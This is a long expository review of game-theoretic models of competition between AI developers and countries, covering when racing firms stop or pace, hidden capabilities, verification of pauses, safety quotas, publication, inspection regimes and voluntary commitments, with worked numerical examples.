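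A firm is more tempted to wait for confirmation when it would lose less by waiting. If the rival turns out to be crazy, a firm that stopped on the agreed date gets 0.74 instead of 1.18, a loss of 0.44. If the rival is rational, a firm that waited has taken an unnecessary risk of disaster. At a detection rate of 0.3, the firm loses 5.6 by waiting. Weighted by the odds of 0.09 that the rival is rational, this loss is 0.50, which is more than 0.44, so the firm stops on the agreed date. At a detection rate of 1, confirmation comes sooner and the loss from waiting is only 3.1, or 0.28 when weighted, so the firm waits. Its rival reasons in the same way, so neither stops.

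The table gives the odds needed for each way of stopping, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Detection rate (average lag) | Odds needed to stop together | Odds needed to stop first | What happens at odds of 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (3.3 units) | 0.08 | 0.35 | Stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria |
| 1 (1 unit) | 0.14 | 0.12 | Every equilibrium is a race that never ends |
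| 2 (0.5 units) | 0.23 | 0.086 | Stopping first can pay |

At odds of 0.09, the joint stop disappears when the detection rate passes about 0.43, and stopping first becomes viable only at about 1.79. Even then the guarantee is weak. At a rate of 2, the chance that two rational firms race forever could still be as high as 90%. If each thought the other as likely to be rational as not, the same formula would put it below 1%. And when the odds are below about 0.05, even instant detection does not help. (The paper states its results on trust for discount rates above α − β, a condition that its illustrative numbers don't meet, but all the payoffs compared here are still finite.)

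With these numbers, the reversal occurs only in a narrow range, when a firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at between about 7% and 12%. If such low estimates were accurate, two rational firms would hardly ever meet and a disaster would be nearly certain at any detection rate, so the result matters more when firms underestimate the chance that their rival is rational. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, the range rises to about 34% to 42%, a level of distrust that is easier to imagine between rival companies or governments. A joint stop in that range would be more robust if neither side could delay its own part to check on the other's, for instance because a third party halted both at the same moment.

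### Pacing development to match safety work

Companies that slow down can usually speed up again, and some of what makes a model dangerous today may be manageable after more research. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models both. Each firm can develop at any speed from 0 to 1 and change its speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms face a hazard that can grow with the distance above the threshold. If they pause, the hazard continues until the threshold catches up.

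Firms race when they develop at full speed, and pace when they hold capability growth to what safety work can keep up with, which here means moving at speed *g* along the threshold. The simplest case has a constant hazard λ above the threshold and the same profit formula as before. Two firms start level with each other and at the threshold. If both pace forever, each is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) times its current profit. If both race forever, the multiple is 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ). Racing is worth more to both when λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the extra profit growth from racing together.

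Above that level, both firms would prefer to pace, but one of them cannot always bring this about alone. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that always races. The leader can slow to speed *g* and avoid the hazard until the rival catches up, but meanwhile it gives up (1 − *g*)α of profit growth. This is more than the firms would give up by slowing together, because the rival's progress continues either way. The leader gains from slowing alone only if λ is above (1 − *g*)α.

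When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium but permanent pacing is not. Between the two cutoffs, both are equilibria. Above the higher cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium but racing at all times is not. (If the hazard grows with distance, the same cutoffs apply to an average of it, weighted by its effect on the value of racing.) In an example with α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing 0.34, yet a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.

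Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, because firms that pace then give up less growth. Making the technology less hazardous weakens their incentive to pace. If a safety measure cut the hazard from 0.9 to 0.4 without raising the threshold's speed, pacing would stop being an equilibrium, and the firms would race above the threshold, where a disaster is eventually certain. Stafford and colleagues found a similar danger in modest safety improvements, but for a different reason.

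Even very patient firms may not avoid this. Repeated dealings, which Askell and colleagues thought might help AI companies cooperate, can usually sustain cooperation if the players care enough about the future, but a catastrophe ends the game. In *Catastrophe and Cooperation*, Heijnen and Dam (2018) studied climate agreements between countries facing a possible catastrophe and found that patience no longer guarantees that the countries can sustain the best outcome for all. With a constant hazard, Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs don't depend on the discount rate.

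Pacing also has to start early enough. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, two firms that are level but already above the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.12 time units. If it would take longer, they lose too much by waiting, so they race, even in the equilibrium where they would have paced from the start. If firms discount the future at 10% a year, one time unit in this example is 30 years, so the limit is a little under four years.

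### Capability that rivals cannot see

So far each firm has seen its rival's progress as it happens. In practice, a developer may keep its best model inside the company for months, so Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag *L*. A firm's progress becomes visible to its rival, and starts to affect profits and risk, only after *L* units of time.

A firm that has promised to pace can now race in secret. By the time its rival finds out, it has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. The rival then races too, but because both firms are now at full speed, the lead is permanent. A longer lag makes the lead larger and so increases the temptation to race in secret.

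With a constant hazard, one can work out by hand the longest lag at which firms will keep pacing. Cheating is worth

*B*(*L*) = 1/*a* + exp(−*aL*)(1/*b* − 1/*a*),

where *a* = *r* − α + β*g* + λ applies while the rival is still pacing and *b* = *r* − α + β + λ applies once it races. At a hazard of 0.9 in the example above, *a* is 2.4 and *b* is 2.9. Cheating is worth 0.34 if the rival finds out at once and approaches 0.42 if it never does. Pacing is worth 0.40, and cheating reaches that value at a lag of 0.61 time units. Below this limit, pacing is an equilibrium, and above it neither firm can rely on the other.

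| Hazard per time unit | Hazard per year, if firms discount at 10% a year | With no lag | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3% | Racing, no permanent pacing | None |
| 0.6 | 2.0% | Racing or pacing | 0.09 units (2.6 years) |
| 0.7 | 2.3% | Racing or pacing | 0.20 units (6 years) |
| 0.9 | 3.0% | Racing or pacing | 0.61 units (18 years) |
| 1.2 | 4.0% | Pacing, no racing at all times | Any lag |

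Hidden capability therefore matters only at intermediate hazards. When the hazard is low, firms race even if they can see each other's capabilities, and when it is high, secret racing is too dangerous to be worth it. At intermediate hazards, joint racing is also an equilibrium however long the lag, so earlier disclosure makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

Measured in years, these limits are much longer than the few months a developer might keep a model to itself. With this conversion, a six-month lag would matter only if the annual hazard were within about a tenth of a percentage point of the lower cutoff, 1.7%. But the conversion also implies that racing together raises profits by only about 3% a year, far too slow for AI companies. If the example's rates applied per year instead, the limit at a hazard of 0.7 would be about ten weeks, but firms would then be discounting next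 year's profits by 95%. The formula can't combine very fast lasting growth with ordinary discounting, because future profits would add up to infinity. The formula shows that a longer lag makes pacing harder, but not whether a lag of months is long enough to matter.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the lag by tracking a company's internal research. That would require news to reach the rival quickly, but METR's review of Anthropic's data took about eleven weeks. The rival would only need to know whether the other company was keeping to the agreed pace, which an evaluator could report without revealing methods. This would disclose much less than the capability figures that OpenAI published in November.

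The model also assumes that an AI system has no effects until it is deployed, although developers already use their strongest systems to speed up their own research. A company that raced in secret could therefore build a lead larger than (1 − *g*)*L*, which would make cheating more attractive. But an unreleased system might also cause a disaster. Some of the risk of cheating would then come earlier, which would make cheating less attractive, but the rival would be exposed to a danger it didn't know about.

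### A pause between countries while computing power grows

The time a rival needs to benefit from cheating may also change during an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two countries, a leader and a follower, stop capability research but continue safety research. The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had halted, because 81% of its progress at first comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source runs out as the gap closes.

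The gap between the leader and the follower stays the same during the pause, but the stock of computing power keeps growing, doubling every six months in Gan's main example. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more computing power and closes the same gap faster. A follower that broke the pause after one year would need 8.6 months to catch up, and one that broke it after two years would need 5.7 months. The leader has that long to discover the breach and restart its own research.

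Each country pays for monitoring that has some chance per month of revealing a secret programme. The chance needed to deter cheating is surprisingly low at first. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an undetected breakout is worth 3.2, and a race after a detected breakout is worth 1.0. A 32% chance of detection within 12 months is enough to deter cheating, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three, so monitoring that deters cheating may still be unlikely to detect it.

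As the catch-up time shrinks, the countries must monitor each other more intensively to keep the same chance of detection. Just before the end of month 19, the cost of monitoring exceeds what either country gains from the agreement, and cooperation stops being an equilibrium. Halving the cost of monitoring would postpone this to month 31.8, and doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. If the leader needed a month to restart its research, cooperation would stop being an equilibrium at month 14.8. Cooperation would also end sooner between countries that are more alike. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, though still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, and an agreement could not start at the original monitoring cost.

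The dates mean little in themselves, because Gan chose illustrative values for how much countries care about survival and control. The mechanism depends on continued growth in computing power, which Gan takes as given but which a limit on new chips would slow or stop. The monitoring cost covers only resources, not the security risk of admitting a rival's inspectors. Gan also assumes that merely being overtaken during the pause is a serious loss, even though the leader in the main example would still reach the final level of AI first after restarting on schedule.

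Extreme danger can weaken this kind of agreement. Gan's underlying scenario gives an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. When that figure replaces the milder risks in the main example, the leader would rather let a cheating follower continue than restart the race, so its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research during the pause makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after about six months. Cooperation is then possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can pace without threats when the hazard is high, because secret racing harms the firm that does it, whereas Gan's countries accept the risk for the sake of strategic control.

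### More firms, disputed risks and losses to others

These models have two players, but several companies in at least two countries are developing frontier AI. Fudenberg and Koh note that under perfect observation the ceiling still holds with any number of firms. Each firm that stops knows the remaining firms will see it stop, and this continues until only one firm is left, which prefers to stop too. They don't solve the case where many firms learn of each other's stops late or doubt that their rivals are rational, and it is probably harder. If a company had four rivals and thought each was 90% likely to be rational, independently of the others, it would see only a 66% chance that all four were. Fudenberg and Koh also conjecture that if the hazard depended on how many firms were near the frontier, one firm's stop would make it safer for the others to continue, and so might lengthen the race.

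In both papers, firms also know and agree on how the hazard depends on technology, whereas AI developers neither know this nor agree about it. In the exponential example, a firm that believed the hazard to be 0.4, below its profit growth rate of 0.5, would continue whatever its rival did. It would be acting sensibly on its own estimate, but its rival could not tell it apart from a crazy firm. Disagreement about risk therefore has the same effect as distrust, and faster news about who has stopped does not resolve it. Shared evidence about the danger might help, but only if it convinced the doubtful firm that the hazard was high, because evidence that it was low would give both firms a reason to race.

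*Racing to Ruin* also assumes that the danger ends when development does. Its closing discussion considers a hazard that continues after everyone has stopped, for example because dangerous models remain in use. A firm that stops then still bears the existing risk, so its decision depends on how fast the hazard is growing relative to the sum of the hazard and the discount rate. Suppose that profits grow at a rate of 0.5 with a firm's own technology and the hazard grows at a rate of 0.4. If the hazard starts at 0.2 and ends when development stops, the ceiling is about 2.3 units of technology. If the hazard continues, there is no ceiling, because this relative growth never exceeds 0.4 and so stays below the growth rate of profits. In this version, a higher level of background risk makes the race longer, because firms have less future profit to protect.

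The most important assumption for policy is that a disaster costs firms only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also considered the harm to everyone else. When firms ignore that harm, they only race, even at some very large risks. In the example above, with discounting at 10% a year, two firms that could see each other perfectly would race at any annual hazard below about 1.7%. Over 30 years, a hazard of that size gives a 39% chance of disaster.

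Even when such firms cooperate successfully, the result may not be safe. Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns racing, each waiting while the other races. It exists at some intermediate levels of hazard, when a firm's profits grow fast enough with its own technology. Both firms earn more than they would by pacing, but they accept a risk of disaster that pacing would avoid. Each keeps to the arrangement because it can see whether the other does, and because any departure would start a permanent race.

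## Models of speed, safety effort, open publication and inspection

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm chooses only how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a rate no firm can change. Real developers also divide computing power and staff among capability research, safety and serving customers, decide how much of their research to publish, and choose whether to follow precautions that an inspector might check. One choice can offset another, as when a developer that has to put more resources into safety may take them from serving customers and do as much capability research as before.

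### Why more firms can mean less safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which makes its AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe but delays it. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

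In a simple model of the incentive to hurry, each firm's chance of building AGI first equals its share of the industry's total speed. A monopolist gains nothing by hurrying, because it will win anyway. If one of two equal firms becomes 1% faster, its chance of winning rises by about 0.5% of its previous value. For one of ten equal firms, the rise is about 0.9%. As the number of firms grows, each firm's safety effort also matters less to it, because it is less likely to build the first AGI.

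In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, extra teams could sometimes reduce risk because each brought its own capability, whereas the firms in this model split a fixed stock of resources.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, reaching AGI has a negative expected value when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, but the firms still race to reach it. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

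Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached a similar result for two firms, and Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, restates the payoffs in a form that is easy to work through. The firm that deploys first expects

(1 − *f*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*,

and the firm that follows expects

*fpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*.

Here *V* is the value of the technology, *f* is the follower's share of it, *p* is the probability that deployment is safe, *D* is each firm's loss in a disaster and *I* is the leader's investment. The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − *p*)*D*, is the same in both formulas, so it doesn't affect whether a firm would rather lead or follow.

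Suppose that *V* is 3, *f* is 10%, *p* is 80%, *D* is 10 and *I* is 1. The leader's expected payoff is −0.84 and the follower's is −1.76. Each firm prefers to lead, although both would be better off if neither deployed. With the other values unchanged, leading is better than following when *V* is above 1.56, but it has a positive expected value only when *V* is above 4.17. If the follower received 40% of the gains instead of 10%, both cutoffs would be 6.25 and neither firm would race at an expected loss.

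This reasoning requires each firm to believe that if it does not deploy, its rival will. If a firm could see its rival holding back and expected that to continue, it would instead compare leading with nobody deploying.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the effect of a government restricting resources such as computing power also depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the critical number. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also makes AGI more dangerous if the number of firms is above the critical number, but safer if it is below, because firms can then put resources into safety as well as speed. Limiting computing power in a market with few firms could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

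A firm can also slow its rivals by credibly committing to caution. They then feel less pressure to hurry, and all the firms can end up better off. A public project that put safety first could have the same effect on private firms, although it would also add a competitor. Bueno de Mesquita suggested that companies investing billions in AI may ask for regulation out of self-interest, because a common rule would relieve the pressure on them to sacrifice safety.

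### A prize for arriving early and a hazard that every lab shares

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much of the danger in one takeoff scenario comes from competition. The takeoff begins with a model that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose a constant share of their computing power for capability research, devote another 5% to safety, and use the rest to serve customers. Each lab's computing power doubles every six months.

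Safety research builds knowledge that makes every later stage less dangerous. A year of it at the 5% share cuts the hazard at any later level of capability by 64%. Slower development lets a lab reach each level with more of this knowledge, but it also keeps dangerous systems in use for longer at each level. If safety research produced no lasting knowledge, slowing down would only prolong the exposure. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites a related result by Trammell and Aschenbrenner that faster development can lower total risk when stagnation is itself dangerous.

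A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize. Arriving a month earlier multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. A lab a year ahead of both rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

Consider whether it is worth delaying by one more month. The benefit is a fall in cumulative hazard, which is the hazard rate added up over the takeoff. (For small values it is close to the probability of catastrophe.) The required fall depends on who decides:

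- Under a common rule, all the labs arrive together, so a delay changes nobody's chance of winning. The only cost is that profits come later. With a monthly discount rate *r* of 0.25%, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points.
- A lab acting alone slows only its own research, which causes one third of the industry's hazard. It still bears the full cost of waiting, so it demands three times the reduction, or 0.75 points.
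- A delay also gives rivals a better chance at the prize. This adds κ(*N* − 1)π, where κ is the contest's sensitivity to arrival dates (0.075 per month), *N* is the number of labs and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (one half). The addition is 7.5 points.

A racing lab therefore accepts a month's delay only if the delay lowers cumulative hazard by about 8.3 points, 33 times the reduction the common rule requires. The table shows the consequences. The takeoff length in the second row is calculated from the paper's formula, and the other figures are Gan's.

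| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard from its own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

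The contest for the prize and the uncounted hazard reinforce each other, because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger gives every gain from speed three times as much weight relative to the danger. How much each contributes therefore depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in the probability of catastrophe between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the uncounted hazard closes only 39% of the original gap, so the contest's average contribution is 65%.

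Even with a research share of 0.06%, the takeoff ends within six years because computing power keeps growing. After 69 months a lab would have about 2,900 times its initial computing power, and 0.06% of that is more than the lab started with. The model assumes this growth, although investors might not pay for it while progress was so slow. The last row of the table, which still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe, is probably closer to what a government could enforce.

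In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe in a race also rises with the number of labs, from 53% with two to 81% with four or five. With four or five, the labs put everything they do not use for safety into capability research. Each additional lab has its own computing power, so this result, unlike that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, does not depend on splitting a fixed stock.

### What the scenario assumes

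Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also used that example's judgment that strict safety regulation would lower the risk to about 40% to set how quickly safety research reduces the hazard. Gan assumed the 50% research share and chose the contest's sensitivity so that racing labs would settle on that share. The model calculates how far a common rule would depart from this race, but it provides no independent reason to expect the race.

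Gan repeated the exercise with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8%, with a research share of 0.72% and, by the paper's formula, a takeoff of about 48 months. A racing lab's required hazard reduction is 6.9 times the common rule's, instead of 33 times. The contest also explains less of the gap. Its share is 69% if it is removed first, 20% if second, and 44% on average, so the uncounted hazard is on average the larger cause.

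The calibration breaks down when the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%. Labs would then spend more than half their computing power on research even if speed had no effect on the prize. A risk that low is plausible. Surveys that Gan cites found median estimates of 5 to 10% among AI researchers, although they did not ask about a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous. The calibration also fails for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months. If the contest's sensitivity is kept at its original value instead of being recalibrated, labs race even harder in a short takeoff, because a month of delay then reduces the danger less.

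### Safety quotas, audits and one lab's restraint

If every lab had to give 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the risk from racing would fall to 53.6% in the scenario with a 75% risk at full speed. Adding a common rule on research would lower it to 4.1%, only slightly below the 5.8% under that rule with the usual 5% for safety.

Part of the quota's benefit disappears because the labs raise the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to 75%. Safety and research then use all of it, leaving none for customers. The labs can do this because the model leaves customer revenue out of their payoff. A real company that depended on its customers would probably speed up less, so the quota might work better in practice than the 53.6% found in the model.

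Better safety research would similarly lead racing labs to speed up. If it produced knowledge 25% faster, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at the original speed, but only to 66% once labs sped up. Across the improvements Gan tested, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

Gan uses these calculations to assess the White House agreement of September 2026, which provides for audits but sets no speed limit. Audits could make the labs safer by increasing their safety effort or making it more effective. They would not slow the race in the model, because each lab would gain as much as before by speeding up. An audit that could delay a release would affect speed directly, but Gan does not model one.

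Restraint by a single lab reduces risk much less than a common rule. If one of the three labs cuts its research share to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction from applying the same limit to all three. The risk would still fall to about 61% if the rivals did not respond, so most of the reduction comes from the restrained lab itself.

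Gan's analysis also qualifies the claim that one firm's commitment will slow the others. When a rival slows slightly, a lab is more likely to win. It then has more to lose in a catastrophe, but a further head start may also be worth more to it. The first effect is stronger, and the lab slows too, if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value that each lab keeps whether it wins or loses, where *N* is the number of labs. This is always true with two labs, but the prize must be more than three times that value with three labs, eight times with four, and 15 times with five. If the prize is smaller, labs respond to a rival's slight restraint by speeding up. In a market with several leading labs, a commitment may therefore fail to slow the others even if they all believe it.

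### When publication removes the race and when it tightens it

In Gan's model, a common rule can stop the race, and so can full publication. If every lab published all its capability findings immediately, all the labs would be working from the same frontier. No lab could get ahead by doing more research, so the prize would no longer reward speed.

Publication would also make each lab take the whole hazard into account. If one of three labs does extra research, it brings everyone's arrival forward and raises the hazard, each by a third as much as if all three had done it. The lab therefore weighs the benefit of speed against the danger in the same proportion as the whole industry would. In equilibrium the average research share is 0.06%, the same as under the common rule.

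In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) argued that sharing source code, scientific results and possibly information about capabilities could make the competition closer just before advanced AI arrives. A developer might then be able to win only by giving up every safety method that takes time or reduces performance. He considered openness about safety measures and developers' goals more likely to be good.

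The two arguments differ in what they assume about the end of the race. Gan assumes that a lab can never turn its own research into a lead, even at the last step. Bostrom is concerned that publication brings rivals closer together but still leaves them to finish separately, so that a small advantage decides who wins. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with public information and an enmity of 0.5, narrowing the leader's margin from 0.3 to 0.1 would cut the safety level it can maintain from 0.6 to 0.2. Partial openness could therefore be worse than secrecy, even if complete openness would be better than both.

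The condition of complete openness is hard to meet. In Gan's calibration, a lab three months ahead of two evenly matched rivals would win about 39% of the time instead of 33%, so some of the competition would remain if labs delayed publication by three months. Labs also differ in how quickly they can use what others publish. Bostrom noted that companies do open research partly to build "absorptive capacity", the skill needed to keep up with the latest work. A lab with more of this skill, or more computing power, could pull ahead even if every lab received the findings on the same day.

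Published findings may also bring in new competitors. If a fourth lab used them to reach the frontier while the others kept some of their research private, the contest would continue with one more participant. Foreign labs could use the findings without publishing their own, a possibility that Gan leaves out.

Most disclosure by AI companies is very different from what Gan describes. The internal capability figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 could change what rivals believe about the gap, but they do not create a shared frontier.

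### When penalties for shortcuts help

Inspection makes shortcuts riskier but leaves the prize in place. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, used evolutionary game theory to study when inspection is useful. Players in such a model tend to copy others who earn more rather than calculate their best strategy, and the model shows which behaviour spreads.

In the model, pairs of developers race through *W* rounds of development. A safe developer pays a cost *c* in each round. An unsafe developer avoids this cost and works *s* times as fast, but if it never takes precautions, it has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its earnings. Each round brings sales worth *b*, and the first to finish wins a prize *B*. In the main examples, *c* is 1, *b* is 4, *B* is 10,000 and *s* is 1.5.

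In a race of 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round and matters far more than sales. If both developers are safe, they finish together and split the prize. If both are unsafe, they also split it, but they finish *s* times as fast and keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*. Measured per round, they earn more by being safe if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means that

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

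Safe conduct needs a higher risk of disaster to spread. Imagine a developer whose rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If it is safe, it gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If it is unsafe, it gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. That is three times as much in total, before allowing for its greater speed and the risk of disaster. Safe conduct therefore spreads only if 3*s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or

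*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

| Speed of an unsafe developer (*s*) | Developers earn more if all are safe when *p* is above | Safe conduct spreads when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 78% |
| 2 | 50% | 83% |
| 4 | 75% | 92% |

Between the two thresholds, all developers would be better off if everyone were safe, but unsafe conduct spreads, so penalties help. Above the upper threshold, developers act safely without penalties. Below the lower one, penalties reduce risk-taking that would have raised average earnings, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation.

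This definition of over-regulation counts only the developers' earnings. With *s* = 4, unsafe development comes out ahead in the model even if it ends in disaster 70% of the time, because a 30% chance of winning four times as fast is worth more than winning safely. That might be acceptable for a product failure that ruins only its maker, but it would be absurd for a catastrophe that harms the public. Han and colleagues found the same pattern when the racers shared the damage among themselves, but that version also leaves out everyone else.

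Inspection can matter more in a long race than in a short one. An unsafe developer exposed by an inspector loses its sales for that round, which are worth a few units at most. This loss is trivial in a short race, where the prize is worth 100 units per round, but matters much more in a race of a million rounds, where the prize is worth only 0.01 units per round.

The effect of inspection can be calculated from the payoffs in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020). Without inspection, safe conduct spreads in the long race when the risk of disaster is above 64%, although at any risk above 50% developers would jointly earn more by being safe. If an inspector exposes unsafe developers in half of all rounds, safe conduct spreads even when there is no risk of disaster, although at any risk below 33% developers would then earn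 more by taking shortcuts. The same inspection can therefore be too weak in a short race and, judged by developers' earnings, too strict in a long one.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also found that unsafe conduct is rarer when a few developers have many competitors and most have only a few. A regulator might then influence the whole industry by concentrating on the firms with the most competitors. This approach is less promising for frontier AI, where a handful of companies all compete with one another.

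### Promises with penalties attached

A regulator can tell whether a race lies between the two thresholds only if it knows how dangerous shortcuts are and how much time they save. It will rarely know either in advance. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) therefore studies penalties that apply only to developers that have promised to be safe.

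In one model, two developers can agree before a race to take precautions. If one breaks the agreement, the other or an outside institution slows it down. A developer that refuses to sign faces no penalty, but it gains no lead by refusing, because a rival that was willing to sign then takes shortcuts too.

In one example, punishing a developer that breaks a safety agreement lowers that developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's speed by 0.3. When the risk of disaster is low, most developers openly decline to sign the agreement and take shortcuts. At intermediate risks, the most common strategy is to sign, act safely and punish those who break the agreement. At high risks, developers mostly act safely without an agreement. Penalising all unsafe conduct, rather than only broken agreements, suppresses much of the risk-taking that raises earnings when the risk of disaster is low. If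 punishment slows the punisher as much as the developer being punished, some developers sign agreements and then break them.

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, because each lab would gain by breaking it. This is compatible with Han and colleagues' result, because Gan's model has no penalty for breaking the pledge. But Han and colleagues assume that each side can see whether the other was safe in the previous round, and AI companies can't easily observe how much safety work a rival has done. Even if they could, companies would sign a pledge only when safety served their joint interest, which does not include the public's interest.

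### Paying inspectors who can choose how hard to look

An inspector could provide the missing information, but careful inspection is expensive. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a system in which AI companies must use government-licensed private inspectors. A careful inspector spends 1 unit more than a lax one and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a lax inspector never does. Companies see which kind of inspector they have before they decide whether to be safe.

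The government can pay inspectors in two ways. A bounty rewards an inspector for each unsafe company it catches. A "vigilant" payment goes to every inspector, but the government takes it back from any that missed an unsafe company. The table shows inspectors' earnings, calculated from the paper's formulas, when either payment is 1.2.

| Companies' conduct | Bounty, careful inspector | Bounty, lax inspector | Vigilant payment, careful inspector | Vigilant payment, lax inspector |
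|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe whoever inspects | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Unsafe whoever inspects | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a careful inspector | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

A bounty does not keep companies safe for long, although it seems efficient because the government pays only for results. Companies soon learn to be safe when a careful inspector arrives, so the inspector catches nobody and loses 1. Inspectors then stop investing in careful inspection, and companies go back to taking shortcuts. A larger bounty would not solve this, because a careful inspector would still catch nobody.

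The vigilant payment works in the last row of the table, where the inspector's care determines what the companies do. It must exceed 1, the extra cost of careful inspection. But if companies become safe whoever inspects them, a lax inspector earns 1.2 and a careful one only 0.2. Inspectors then become less careful, and companies can start taking shortcuts again.

In Bova and colleagues' model, a detection rate of about 60% gave the best results on average across a range of speeds and risks. Higher rates also deterred shortcuts that would have increased the companies' earnings. Those earnings are the same narrow measure of welfare that Han and colleagues use, and Bova and colleagues also tested their model without it. When the harm to outsiders was about 20% of the benefit of having new AI sooner, over-regulation mattered much less, and they judged higher detection rates and larger payments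 to be justified.

They also compared the private inspectors with a government inspector that had the same detection rate. The government inspector deterred all unsafe conduct between Han and colleagues' two thresholds, while the private inspectors left some undeterred. It also penalised much more of the risk-taking that raised earnings at low risk, because it never gave up. If a catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the industry, this persistence looks more like an advantage.

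In practice, the vigilant payment depends on the government finding out what the inspector missed. If it learns of a failure only after a disaster, withdrawing the payment comes too late. Bova and colleagues therefore treat private inspection as an addition to government monitoring. They mostly leave aside whether inspectors would go easy on the companies that hire them, a problem on which other industries offer evidence.

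Kapelko objects that such models assume a regulator that can compel companies, and proposes one that companies would join voluntarily. It would help labs pool data and computing power, charge them a fee equal to the extra danger from their faster progress, and spend the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In the two-firm example above, the probability of safe deployment would have to rise from 80% to 98.75% for neither firm to race at an expected loss.

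Kapelko proves that the fund would eventually reach the required level if the research it paid for had little effect on capability. If the research also made models much more capable, expanding the scheme could not fix the problem and might speed up the race. Even in the favourable case, the fund has to reach that level before a firm decides to deploy.

### When firms gain by competing on safety

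In all these models, a firm that takes more care gives up some speed and gains no customers by being careful. Safety would become an advantage only if the prize depended on it. By Gan's numbers, a lab that arrives three months after a rival needs some other advantage that multiplies its odds by 1.25 to draw level, and a lab that arrives a year after needs one that multiplies them by 2.5. With customers such as banks or hospitals, a reputation for safety might make up for a few months of delay, but it seems less likely to make up for a year.

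Customers would also need to know which company is safer. A company's own claims are weak evidence, because a careless company can make the same ones. Favorable test results from an outsider with good access are harder for a careless company to match, so scrutiny could let a careful company profit from care it has already taken. This works best if the tests are comparable across companies and customers see the results before they choose a supplier.

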